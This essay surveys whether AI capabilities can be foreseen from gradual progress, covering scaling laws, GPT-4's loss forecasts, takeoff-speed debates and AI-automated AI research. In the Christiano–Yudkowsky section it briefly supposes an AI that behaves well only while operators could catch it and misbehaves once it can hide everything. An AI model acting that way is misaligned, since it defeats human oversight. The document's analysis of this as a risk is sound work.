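# Whether the trajectory of AI capabilities can be foreseen from incremental progress

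## What it would mean to foresee an AI capability

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved incrementally, with each new model somewhat better than the last on most tests. The people who build, study and regulate these systems disagree about how well this progress predicts what comes next. The disagreement matters most for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks without human help or coaching a novice through making a biological weapon. A capability here means something a model can do when someone gives it a suitable prompt, tools and effort, whether or not anyone has tried yet. Much of the difficulty in foreseeing capabilities arises because a model can have one for some time before anybody finds out.

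### How developers train and test a model

Today's leading systems are neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions made of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has an adjustable number called a weight. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that drew on experts from more than 30 countries, describes how developers make these systems. The longest stage is pre-training. In rough outline, a language model is given a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly so that the network would have given a higher probability to the token that did come next. It repeats this across trillions of tokens, over weeks or months.

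Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss. For a single token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer. This is about 2.3 if the probability was one in ten, about 0.7 if it was one in two, and zero if the model was certain and correct. Averaged over a large sample of text, the loss measures how badly the model predicts. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. Bengio and colleagues put the largest runs at more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and estimate that training compute for the models that use the most has grown about fivefold a year.

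A freshly pre-trained model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Developers therefore add post-training, in which they train the model further on worked examples and reward it for good answers. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. This complicates forecasting, because a formula that relates pre-training compute to loss omits both.

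Developers test what the finished model can do with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored in a fixed way. MMLU, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. The score depends both on the model and on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show what it can do through prompts, tools or further training. Models that had been bad at adding large numbers abruptly became much better at it once people prompted them to work step by step. A low score may therefore mean that the model lacks the ability, or only that the tester did not elicit it well. Bengio and colleagues conclude that it is difficult to prove with high confidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

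### Four things one might predict

Somebody who calls AI progress predictable could have any of four targets in mind:

- **The loss of the next model.** This is one number, and it tends to fall along a smooth curve as compute grows.
- **The next model's score on a known test.** The forecaster has the test in hand and can look at how earlier models did on it.
- **The date at which an ability arrives.** Here the forecaster has to know how much compute and ingenuity the ability requires, and also how fast both will grow.
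- **An ability that nobody has thought to test.** There is no earlier score to extrapolate from, and possibly no name for the thing.

GPT-4 shows how far apart these can lie. OpenAI released it in March 2023 as the successor to GPT-3.5, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. As OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes, the company forecast the new model's loss shortly after the training run began. Its researchers took models that they had trained in the same way with up to 10,000 times less compute, and fitted the curve

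L(C) = aC<sup>b</sup> + c

to their losses. C is the training compute and c is a floor that no amount of compute removes, since text is never fully predictable. The fit supplies a and b, with b negative, so that the loss falls as compute grows. When the run finished, GPT-4's loss lay almost exactly on the curve.

OpenAI also had fair success forecasting GPT-4's pass rate on HumanEval, a known test of writing short computer programs. It registered forecasts based on models that used up to 1,000 times less compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were accurate for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one.

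Scores on exams written for people improved much less evenly. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom tenth of test takers and GPT-4 in the top tenth, but both got 4 out of 6 on the writing section of the Graduate Record Examination, a test for university applicants. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether a gamble was sensible regardless of how it turned out, accuracy had been falling as models grew but rose with GPT-4, the opposite of what extrapolation would have predicted. OpenAI wrote that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict" in the same pages that describe its successful prediction of the loss.

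Somebody had thought to run each of these tests. OpenAI's staff could not have learned from the loss forecast what else to look for, because a model can gain or lack a whole skill with no visible change in its average loss, the number that researchers predict best. Suppose that one token in a million is the answer to a certain kind of sum, and that a new model goes from guessing blindly among a thousand possible answers to getting every sum right. The loss on those tokens drops from 6.9 to zero, but the average over all text drops by only about 0.000007. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) point out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that even a finished model's makers may not know of an ability until some input happens to draw it out.

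Predicting when an ability will arrive is another difficulty. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms become between two and six times more efficient each year. Over three years, that compounds to a gain of between 8 and 216 times, so a forecaster who knew exactly how much computation an ability required could still be years out on its arrival date. A popular alternative is to follow the trend in a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. However, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

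### Gradual progress and predictable progress

Progress is gradual if the thing being measured moves in small increments, and predictable if someone could have said beforehand where it would go. The two are easy to confuse, but progress can have either property without the other.

MMLU scores are a case of gradual progress that people failed to foresee. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of dangers from AI, reports that when the best score was 44%, forecasters expected it to rise to 57.1%, but it rose to 67.5%. No single leap explains the error, because the model Gopher had reached 60% along the way. Later records were 75.2% and then 86.4%, the second set by GPT-4. The forecasters knew the test and knew that scores were rising, but they underestimated the pace.

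The first nuclear reactor involved a jump that people foresaw. In Chicago in 1942, Enrico Fermi's team stacked graphite and uranium in layers. Below a critical size, a chain reaction in the pile would die out, and above it the reaction would sustain itself. The team measured neutrons as the pile grew, plotted the measurements against the number of layers, and worked out in advance roughly which layer would bring the pile to the critical size. They could do this because they had a theory of what that size was, which no one had nine years earlier. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a statement of Google DeepMind's safety strategy, recalls that Ernest Rutherford dismissed useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine" days before Leo Szilard conceived of the neutron chain reaction.

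AI researchers are closer to Rutherford's position than to Fermi's, at least when predicting particular abilities. They have good curves but no accepted theory of which point on a curve brings which ability. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that scaling laws, the fitted formulas for loss, let researchers predict some results before they pay for a large experiment, but that predictions about deep learning typically hold only in closely related settings.

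Gradual progress can also be fast. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, where the height changes only slightly from one millimetre to the next but the slope is so steep that nobody would want to ski down it. The essay discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI improves continuously. He estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

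### Two intuitions about small steps

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* expresses the intuition that small steps give warning. The company once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most mental work, to arrive in a single moment when toy systems would turn into world-changing ones. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If that is right, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and releasing models step by step lets society find problems while they are still small. Shah and colleagues similarly assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general capability will not make large jumps so long as inputs such as compute and research effort rise fairly gradually. This assumption allows them to test safety methods as they go and plan for the next few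 increases in scale, leaving much more powerful systems for later.

This position is reasonable, and a good deal of experience supports it. Most new models have resembled their predecessors, and a developer who has seen one model mislead its users will know to check for that in the next.

The opposing intuition is that small steps on a chart reveal little about what a system will be able to do. After the event, someone can almost always point to a quantity that moved smoothly, but what matters to the world often depends on a threshold. An intruder who gets through nine locks out of ten is still outside, so progress from the eighth lock to the ninth causes no harm and attracts little notice. The next step is no bigger, but it lets the intruder in. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI, pressed OpenAI on this. Its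 *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* (2025) calls the company's account of the pace of progress confusing and says it is unclear what "continuous" is supposed to mean.

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, uses a historical example to support the opposing view. He grants that extrapolation is often the better method for tasks that AI already does at some minimal level. For tasks it cannot do at all, he thinks extrapolation misleads, because forecasters end up imagining present systems with slightly broader abilities. His example is a table of what AI could do, published in 2016 by the AI researcher Andrew Ng. It omits question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics, the abilities that stood out by 2025. One table proves little about forecasting in general, and Ng was describing the AI of 2016,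 not predicting that of 2025. Still, it is hard to see how anyone could have predicted the later abilities by extrapolating scores on the tasks in the table.

The two camps often make claims about different things. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) holds both that models predictably become more capable as developers spend more and that many important behaviours appear unpredictably, including so-called emergent abilities, which larger models have and smaller ones lack. The dispute is over whether generally smooth progress gives enough warning of the particular abilities that could do severe harm. It can do so only if someone is measuring the right thing and there is time to act on the result. Shah and colleagues do not take that time for granted. They describe progress as continuous relative to inputs but explicitly assume no limit on its speed in calendar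 time, because AI systems that help with AI research could make the inputs grow much faster. OpenAI is cautious too, describing lessons from earlier models as useful but not definitive for new ones.

### Why the answer matters for long-run risk

How people should work on long-run risk, the risk of catastrophe from AI systems much more capable than current ones, depends heavily on how much warning there will be. *Continuity Assumptions*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that gradual progress would allow experiments on systems that resemble the dangerous ones, provide more convincing examples of AI deception to show to doubters, and give overseers the chance to notice that some critical measure is rising faster and to slow down or stop. The essay adds that none of this solves the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, though it gives people a chance to work on that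 problem with evidence.

Without the warning, people have to prepare for a capability before it appears, on evidence that most people will find thin at the time. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma for governments, which risk entrenching rules that do not work if they act early and risk serious harm in the meantime if they wait for proof. Developers face a similar dilemma. Several have policies that require stronger safeguards once a model crosses a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous capability. Safeguards take time to build, so developers need to know in advance that the threshold is near. Individual researchers also face the dilemma when they decide what to work on, while the progress they see in their jobs mostly looks like a slightly better score than last month's.

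Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions. Arguments from first principles and from the history of technology address whether large jumps are likely. Scaling experiments test how well small models predict large ones, and whether abilities appear suddenly or only seem to. Trends over time are evidence about when capabilities will arrive, as are old forecasts, which can now be scored. Surveys, interviews and researchers' own accounts are weak evidence about what AI will do, but they are the main evidence about how much attention its builders give to long-run risk and how frequent small gains affect that attention. The most direct evidence comes from dangerous capabilities that have already arrived, because one can check who foresaw them and whether there was any early warning for the safety rules that rely on it.

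## Arguments from first principles and from the history of technology

People argued about how suddenly AI would advance long before they had scaling curves to extrapolate. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson, who expected gradual change, debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, who expected a leap. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts how Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, later replaced Hanson as the leading gradualist. These debates concern takeoff, the passage from AI about as able as people to AI far more able, and especially what the world will look like just before it.

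### The slightly worse version

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, reasons from the way inventors compete. His argument has three premises:

1. Before anyone can build an incredibly powerful AI, someone can build a slightly worse one.
2. The slightly worse one would itself transform the economy and the military balance, almost as much as its successor.
3. Many people want such a thing and will pay heavily for it, so somebody will build it as soon as it is possible.

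If all three hold, AI will be visibly changing the world before anyone has a system that could take it over. Christiano made this testable by predicting that world output will double over some four-year stretch before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% when he wrote, so people would notice the change without benchmarks. He has put the chance of a one-year doubling without the earlier four-year one at about 30%.

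The argument depends mostly on the third premise. In a small field, one strong team can pull far ahead of everybody else. Christiano gives this explanation for the success of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. Individual programmers had set the earlier records before a large laboratory entered the field, and he thinks even that jump was equal to only a few years of ordinary progress. He expects few such easy wins once an industry has spent trillions of dollars looking for them.

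In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through the essay section by section and then argued with its author (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). Yudkowsky grants the first premise but thinks it implies very little. The reactor in Chicago was almost critical only about an hour before it became critical. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but these were not slightly slower aeroplanes. He rejects the inference that a precursor with 95% of the technology will have a good share of the effects. He asks which company had 95% of Amazon's ideas and now has a tenth of its value.

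He gives several reasons for thinking that the effects of AI can lag behind its capabilities and then jump. One is that the outside world has thresholds. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if regulators account for most of the delay. Another is that an AI's incentives may change abruptly. An AI able to hide 95% of what it was doing would behave well because its operators would otherwise catch it, but an AI able to hide everything might misbehave. The gain in skill is small, but the operators would have seen only good behaviour until then.

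Yudkowsky's third reason is feedback. In a reactor, the number of neutrons in each generation is the number in the last multiplied by some factor. If the factor is 0.999, a million neutrons dwindle to about 45 after 10,000 generations. If it is 1.001, they grow to about 22 billion. He expects self-improving AI to have a similar threshold, so he doubts that mediocre self-improvement would give years of notice before powerful self-improvement.

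None of this makes a leap unforeseeable. Fermi's team foresaw theirs, though with the kind of theory that AI researchers lack.

### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky's most frequent example is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Chimpanzee brains have nearly all the machinery of human ones, and evolution had time to add only a modest number of genes between the two. Yet humans build nuclear plants, while chimpanzees do not get even a tenth of the way. Natural selection favored humans who were good at chipping handaxes and outwitting each other, and the same abilities turned out to extend to nuclear physics, metallurgy and everything else a nuclear plant requires.

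Christiano replies that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not for making animals useful, and that a quantity nobody is optimising can rise suddenly while the optimised one changes smoothly. AI developers will be optimising for usefulness, so he argues that it should rise steadily.

Yudkowsky thinks this misses what the case shows about the space of possible designs. Whatever evolution was selecting for, a small change opened up a huge range of abilities at once, and developers might find such a change too. This seems right, but a single case in the history of life is weak evidence of how soon developers would find one, or of whether AI without it would already have transformed the economy by then.

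Christiano's reply is a better reason to expect warning about AI's commercial value than about its dangers. If features that nobody is optimising can change abruptly, the abilities least likely to grow smoothly are the ones nobody is trying to build. Developers work hard on programming skill, and skill at breaking into computers may rise along with it, but they do not try to make models better at deceiving them.

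A different weakness of Yudkowsky's position is that it rules out so little in advance. When he and Christiano discussed Codex, OpenAI's 2021 programming model, Christiano suggested that its value might start below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or leapt ahead within two, so neither outcome could count in his favour. He also thought Christiano's focus on economic output was misplaced, because he expected growth to stay near 5% a year until an AI killed everyone. They eventually settled on a bet about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

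### How often technologies jump

A debater chose Bitcoin and the Wright brothers to make a point, so these examples cannot show how common jumps are. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, tried to count jumps in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2020). The group asked people to suggest technologies that might have advanced suddenly, and added its own suggestions. For each technology, it chose a measure, such as the span of the longest bridge, and collected the record over time. It expressed each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a record had been growing by 2 metres a year and then grew by 100 metres at once, the jump would equal about 50 years of progress.

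Across nearly forty trends, they found ten events that each clearly brought more than a century's worth of progress at the earlier rate. These included the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the first nuclear weapons, and a ceramic that superconducts at much higher temperatures than any earlier material.

Ten very large jumps show that technology sometimes advances suddenly. Such jumps still look rare, since many of the trends examined run for decades or centuries. The true rate is probably even lower, because people suggested cases that seemed sudden, and the sample therefore contains more jumps than a random one would.

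The rate to apply to AI is harder to determine because it depends on what one measures and how many trends one watches. A bomb that is a great leap in energy per kilogram may not be one in energy per dollar. And if a hundred separate abilities each had a 1% chance of jumping in a given year, the chance that at least one of them jumped would be 63%, so surprises could be frequent even if any one trend rarely jumped.

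A jump need not be a surprise. The builders of the *Great Eastern* knew the ship's size years before its launch, whereas the new superconductors astonished physicists. The AI Impacts count is therefore much better evidence of how often trends break than of how often somebody could have predicted the break.

### Which point on the curve brings which ability

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, argue that a forecaster can extrapolate a trend correctly and still be unable to predict its consequences. The argument appears in *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, a page that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their book about the danger of superhuman AI. They accept that a line which has been straight for many years will often stay straight for another year or two. But people mostly want to know what will happen when the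 line reaches a certain height, and they can't work that out from the line.

Their example is perplexity, which is e<sup>L</sup> for a model with average loss L. A loss of 2.3 gives a perplexity of about 10, which means that the model is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Researchers can project perplexity forward, but nobody could have said in advance how well a model with a given perplexity would play chess. People had to run the models to find out. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody can predict the perplexity at which an AI could kill everyone either, and that better algorithms will make the perplexity graph irrelevant anyway.

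This argument is too strong for abilities with a track record. OpenAI forecast most of GPT-4's results on HumanEval well because smaller models had already solved some of the problems, which gave its researchers a second curve to fit. Researchers could do the same for chess once several models could play it, even badly. But the argument holds where earlier models all score zero or where nobody has a test. The ability to cause a catastrophe is one such case, because researchers have no series of partial catastrophes to plot against loss.

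Steinhardt (2022), in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, raises a similar worry from within machine learning (ML). He starts from the physicist Philip Anderson's observation that a change in quantity can produce a change in kind. For example, 10,000 cars might cross a highway in 15 minutes, while 20,000 take over an hour. Steinhardt sees the same pattern in AI. In today's money, a gigabyte of storage cost over $100,000 in 1981 and around $9,000 in 1990. The lower price made existing programs cheaper to run and also let researchers build systems that learned from large collections of data. IBM published its first statistical translation model in 1988, almost forty years after the idea was proposed. GPT-3 later learned to translate from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had trained it to do so. Its score on a common measure of translation quality rose from 5 to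 25 between the versions with 100 million and 400 million weights.

Steinhardt's series *More Is Different for AI* uses such cases to compare two ways of forecasting. In the engineering approach, researchers look at existing systems, find their problems and trends, and extrapolate. In the philosophy approach, they think about the limit of very advanced systems, using thought experiments that no current system could act out. Steinhardt was mostly an engineer in this sense when he began. He writes in the introduction that, in his experience, committed engineers find philosophy ungrounded and committed philosophers find most engineering irrelevant.

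He then applies the engineer's method, extrapolating trends, to the breaks in trends. He dates four qualitative shifts in AI to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021. The gaps between them are shrinking, so he argues that anyone who extrapolates trends should expect them to break more and more often. The argument is clever, but the evidence is thin because he picked the four cases himself and, as he admits, recent ones come to mind more easily. He did offer to bet on more such shifts.

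A reader objected that all the evidence for sudden change came from engineering, and that none of it showed philosophers predicting anything better. Steinhardt replied that he wasn't claiming either approach was superior. He thought most ML researchers relied on about 95% empiricism and 5% philosophy, and that a more even split would be wiser. He also thought experiments on current systems could reveal a surprising amount about later ones. In an appendix, *More Is Different in Other Domains*, he proposed testing this optimism by seeing whether the young science of machine learning would find robust regularities within five years and, which is harder, whether these would survive repeated qualitative shifts.

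### Starting from the difficulty of the task

If past scores can't be used to predict an ability, a forecaster can instead estimate how hard the ability should be to produce. Erdil recommends this for tasks that AI cannot yet do at all, and points out that the alternative has performed badly. In 2012 Hanson asked AI experts how far their field had come towards human abilities in the previous 20 years, extrapolated their answers, and concluded that the rest would take a century or longer. In 2013 the economists Carl Frey and Michael Osborne assumed that computers could do only what a programmer could specify in rules. Deep learning, in which a network learns a task without being given such rules, soon proved this assumption wrong.

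More recently, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated how much AI would add to economic output over ten years. In Erdil's retracing of the arithmetic, language models could affect about 20% of tasks, automating 23% of those would be profitable, and labour savings would cut the cost of each automated task by about 15%. Together, these figures imply that 4.6% of all tasks would become about 17.6% more productive, for a total gain of about 0.8%. Erdil calls this a reasonable estimate for slightly better versions of existing language models. The estimate leaves out everything AI could not do when economists gathered the figures.

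His own method uses the human brain as proof of what is possible. For any mental task that people can do, he argues, the following would be enough to build a network that does it:

- 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second to run it, which is roughly what people estimate for the brain
- 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train it, since a person of 30 has lived for about a billion seconds
- as much training data as a person takes in while learning
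- a learning algorithm as good as the brain's, which must be fairly compact because the human genome is, and which evolution found using far less than 10<sup>45</sup> operations

Developers already meet the first three conditions for most tasks, and the largest training runs exceed the second by a factor of a hundred. On this account, developers still lack the algorithm.

To estimate when someone will find it, Erdil assumes that the search requires an amount of compute between what people have used so far, perhaps 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>30</sup> operations, and the ceiling of 10<sup>45</sup>. He treats every factor of ten in that range as equally likely. He expects the running total to grow a thousandfold by 2030, which would cover three of the 15 to 19 factors of ten and give a 16% to 20% chance of finding it by then. He halves this to allow for errors in the model and gets a 10% chance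 of human-level AI by 2030. He thinks the true figure is significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm by using more computation than a brain does.

The number depends heavily on the inputs. If the ceiling were 10<sup>36</sup> and people had already used 10<sup>30</sup>, the same calculation would give 50% before halving. The method is more useful for ranking tasks than for predicting their dates, and scientific reasoning is a good task to try it on.

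Erdil argues that AI should be able to do science earlier than it can tidy a kitchen, even though people find science much harder. This is Moravec's paradox, the observation that what is easy for humans tends to be hard for machines and vice versa. Evolution refined seeing and moving over hundreds of millions of years, so people probably have excellent algorithms for those. It had little opportunity to refine scientific reasoning, so people are likely to be inefficient at it. AI also has far more scientific text to learn from than any person could read. A widely cited 2023 study took the opposite view, treating a need for scientific skills as a sign that a job would be hard for language models to do.

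The argument already had some support when Erdil wrote in March 2025, because models had just improved sharply at mathematics after developers let them compute for longer before answering. It is therefore partly an explanation of something already visible. It is also weaker for experimental science, where data come slowly from laboratories and somebody has to handle the equipment, and it doesn't include a year in which any of this should happen. It does give a reason to start testing for an ability before any model shows it.

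### AI that speeds up AI research

Human researchers produced every trend in AI so far. If AI takes over their work, there is no reason to expect those trends to continue at the same rate. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, examines how much this could change the rate of progress. To isolate the effect, it assumes that the stock of computer chips stays fixed and only software improves.

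Better software produces more and better automated researchers, who improve the software further. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more effort. In a simplified model, the outcome depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. If AI does all the research on fixed hardware, software that is twice as efficient does twice as much research per month. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2<sup>(1−r)/r</sup> times as long as the one before. If r is 2, this factor is about 0.71, and doublings come faster and faster. If r is 1, they come at a steady rate. If r is ½, each takes twice as long as the last, so the explosion dies out.

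Forethought concludes that r is probably above 1, because software has improved faster than the number of researchers has grown. One analysis it uses found that the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023 (plausible range 5 to 14 months). Forethought also accounts for improvements made after training, which brings its estimate of the halving time to about 6 months.

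The evidence is suggestive but not strong. Researchers had more computing power every year of that period, so some of the progress that the calculation attributes to their effort may be due to bigger experiments. Algorithms outside AI also have a mixed record. A broad survey found essentially no efficiency gains over several decades in nearly half of the algorithm families.

The usual reply to the feedback argument is that research has bottlenecks. If 40% of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments to finish, the project would go only 2.5 times as fast even if AI did everything else instantly. Fixed hardware limits how many experiments can run at once, and training a new model can take months. Forethought accepts that these bottlenecks would slow progress, but argues that better software would ease them by reducing the compute that experiments and training runs need. This argument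 is strongest if small experiments are a reliable guide to how large systems will behave.

The feedback argument does not require a jump at any point. Christiano imagines AI that first doubles the speed of the whole field, doubles it again six months later, and again three months after that. People could watch this happen, but if the intervals kept halving, the whole sequence would end within a year of the first doubling. Davidson's estimates allow for similar speeds, since his three years for AI to go from 20% of human work to all of it is only a middle figure. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he gives about a 10% chance that this takes less than three months, 25% less than a year, and 80% less than ten years, but warns that the figures are not robust. He thinks it could be fast partly because he expects AI to automate AI research before most other work. The independent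 evaluator METR has already estimated a speed-up in progress at one developer, Anthropic.

### The outside world as a speed limit

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through society gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. Narayanan defended this view against Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, in their exchange *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025). On his account, an AI that books flights or drives cars has to learn from its failures on real tasks in real organisations. This takes time, and people are reluctant to be test subjects when errors are expensive. He therefore expects AI's effects to arrive gradually, whatever happens in the laboratories.

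Cotra disputes the first premise. AI might learn from games, programming and simulations, where practice is easy to get, and apply the skill to messier work. Ten million rounds of video games might reduce the real examples that an AI needs to become a lawyer from ten million to ten thousand. She also doubts that slow adoption is very reassuring. Automating the last job will take a long time because even the most cautious hospital or law firm has to adopt AI first, but the first catastrophic use could come much sooner, since criminals do not wait for regulators. And companies might apply their best systems mainly to AI research, so other fields might see little effect until very late.

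Narayanan gives three reasons for expecting enough warning. He thinks that progress is continuous by default and that good measurement can make it more so. His third reason is that without continuity, the argument for costly precautions would have the same structure as an argument for preparing in case aliens land tomorrow. This third reason concerns what governments can justify and doesn't show that progress will be continuous. He also doesn't think that gradual change makes the distant future foreseeable. He says that somebody in the 1760s could have thought usefully about industrialisation but could not have predicted electricity or computers.

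Unlike Yudkowsky and Christiano in 2021, these two found a good deal that would change at least one of their minds. Narayanan named several observations that would move him:

- an agent that could shop or plan a wedding reliably, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell
- a real-world skill, such as driving or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client, that developers had produced almost entirely in a laboratory
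- a general-purpose assistant, within a year or two, that worked well enough for him to want to use it
- signs that attackers were gaining on defenders in computer security as AI improved

Cotra pressed Narayanan on a harder case, in which the first proper trial found that AI could already talk random high-school students through making smallpox. Narayanan hoped earlier tests would have shown the danger approaching, and he would rather tighten controls on the materials. But he could see some version of a pause being justified if the evidence was compelling and the pause would really keep the ability from attackers. Cotra worried that by then people might wish they had restricted the release of model weights two years earlier. Narayanan did not think future risks justified such restrictions without much more evidence.

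Cotra and Narayanan agreed most about what to measure. Cotra proposed examining AI companies' trials of how much AI speeds up their own staff, and their logs of how it is used. Narayanan strongly supported collecting these data. He said that if the companies were letting AI lead teams, approve purchases and move large sums of money, that would substantially change his views on how suddenly the effects might reach everyone else. Cotra thought outsiders probably would not get to see the data.

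## Predicting a larger model from smaller ones

Experiments can settle part of this dispute. Researchers can train a series of small models, predict how a larger one will do, then train the larger one to check the prediction. They have done this many times since 2020. Forecasts of the loss are usually good, but forecasts of the score on a particular test range from excellent to worthless. Methods published in 2025 and 2026 have improved forecasts of test scores.

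### Fitting a scaling law

The usual formula is the one OpenAI used for GPT-4, written here with the floor first:

L(C) = L<sub>0</sub> + a·C<sup>−b</sup>

L<sub>0</sub> is the floor, a sets the size of the gap above it, and b, now positive, sets how fast the gap closes. If b is 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the gap by about 11%, since 10<sup>−0.05</sup> is about 0.89. Halving the gap takes about a million times the compute (2<sup>20</sup>). If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, that increase would take between eight and nine years.

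To fit the formula, researchers train several models with increasing compute and measure each one's loss on text that was not in its training data. A program then finds the values of L<sub>0</sub>, a and b that best fit the measurements. Suppose the fitted L<sub>0</sub> is 1.7, and the losses at 10<sup>20</sup> and 10<sup>21</sup> operations are 2.70 and 2.59. The gap between the loss and L<sub>0</sub> shrinks from 1.00 to 0.89, so b is 0.05, and the formula predicts a loss of 2.41 at 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

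The floor is hard to estimate from small runs. A curve with no floor can pass through the same two losses, and it predicts 2.39 at 10<sup>23</sup>, almost the same as the curve with a floor. At 10<sup>30</sup>, however, the curve with a floor predicts 2.02 and the one without predicts 1.79. Both fit the small models perfectly, so the small runs give no basis for choosing between them at that scale.

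Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used curves without a floor, though they noted that loss must eventually flatten. They trained models with up to 1.5 billion weights on up to 23 billion tokens. Loss fell as a power of compute with an exponent of about 0.05, and some trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude. The network's shape, such as its depth relative to its width, had little effect on loss.

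They also used the fits to advise developers on how to use more compute. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so C ≈ 6ND, where C is the total number of operations, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens. They recommended that N grow as C<sup>0.73</sup> and D as C<sup>0.27</sup>. A developer with ten times the compute would then make the model 5.4 times larger but train it on only 1.9 times as much text.

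This advice was wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the compute. One of their three methods, which *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) describes in an attempt to replicate the work, was to fit

L(N, D) = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

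E is again the floor. The second term is the loss from having too few weights, and the third is the loss from having too little text. If a developer enlarges the model without adding data, the third term stays the same, and extra weights eventually reduce the loss very little.

To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the weights and four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tests. It also set the MMLU record that had surprised forecasters, and its lead of about seven points over Gopher came from using the same compute differently.

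*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) finds two main reasons why Kaplan and colleagues got a different answer. They studied smaller models, and they left out the embedding weights, which turn tokens into lists of numbers and make up a much larger share of small models than of large ones. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) adds a third cause, the length of the warm-up at the start of training. These seemingly minor choices sent developers in the wrong direction for two years.

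Small runs are still easy to get wrong. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million weights and tested the predictions on models of up to 268 million. The results depended most on how carefully they tuned the hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, they could see no law. A rough one appeared with 64 combinations, and it became accurate only with 256. Small models need this much tuning because few settings suit them. About 8% of random combinations came close to the best achievable loss at 4 million weights, compared with 28% at 134 million. The researchers warn that even with good tuning, extrapolating the loss compounds small errors, and they trust small runs more for comparing designs.

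### What OpenAI could and could not predict

GPT-4 remains the best-known case of a developer making such a prediction in advance. The loss that OpenAI forecast from much smaller runs was the loss on its own internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. For the coding problems in HumanEval, it fitted

−mean(log(pass rate)) = α·C<sup>−k</sup>

The pass rate is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed, and the mean is over a group of problems of similar difficulty. The logarithm makes early progress visible. If the pass rate on a problem rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100 and then to one in ten, a test that allows one attempt at each stage will usually record three failures, but the negative natural logarithm of the pass rate falls from 6.9 to 4.6 to 2.3.

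The method works only if every model in the fit solves every problem in the group at least once, given enough attempts. This is presumably why OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. It also limits the method to the easier part of forecasting capabilities, which is predicting performance on problems that smaller models can already sometimes solve.

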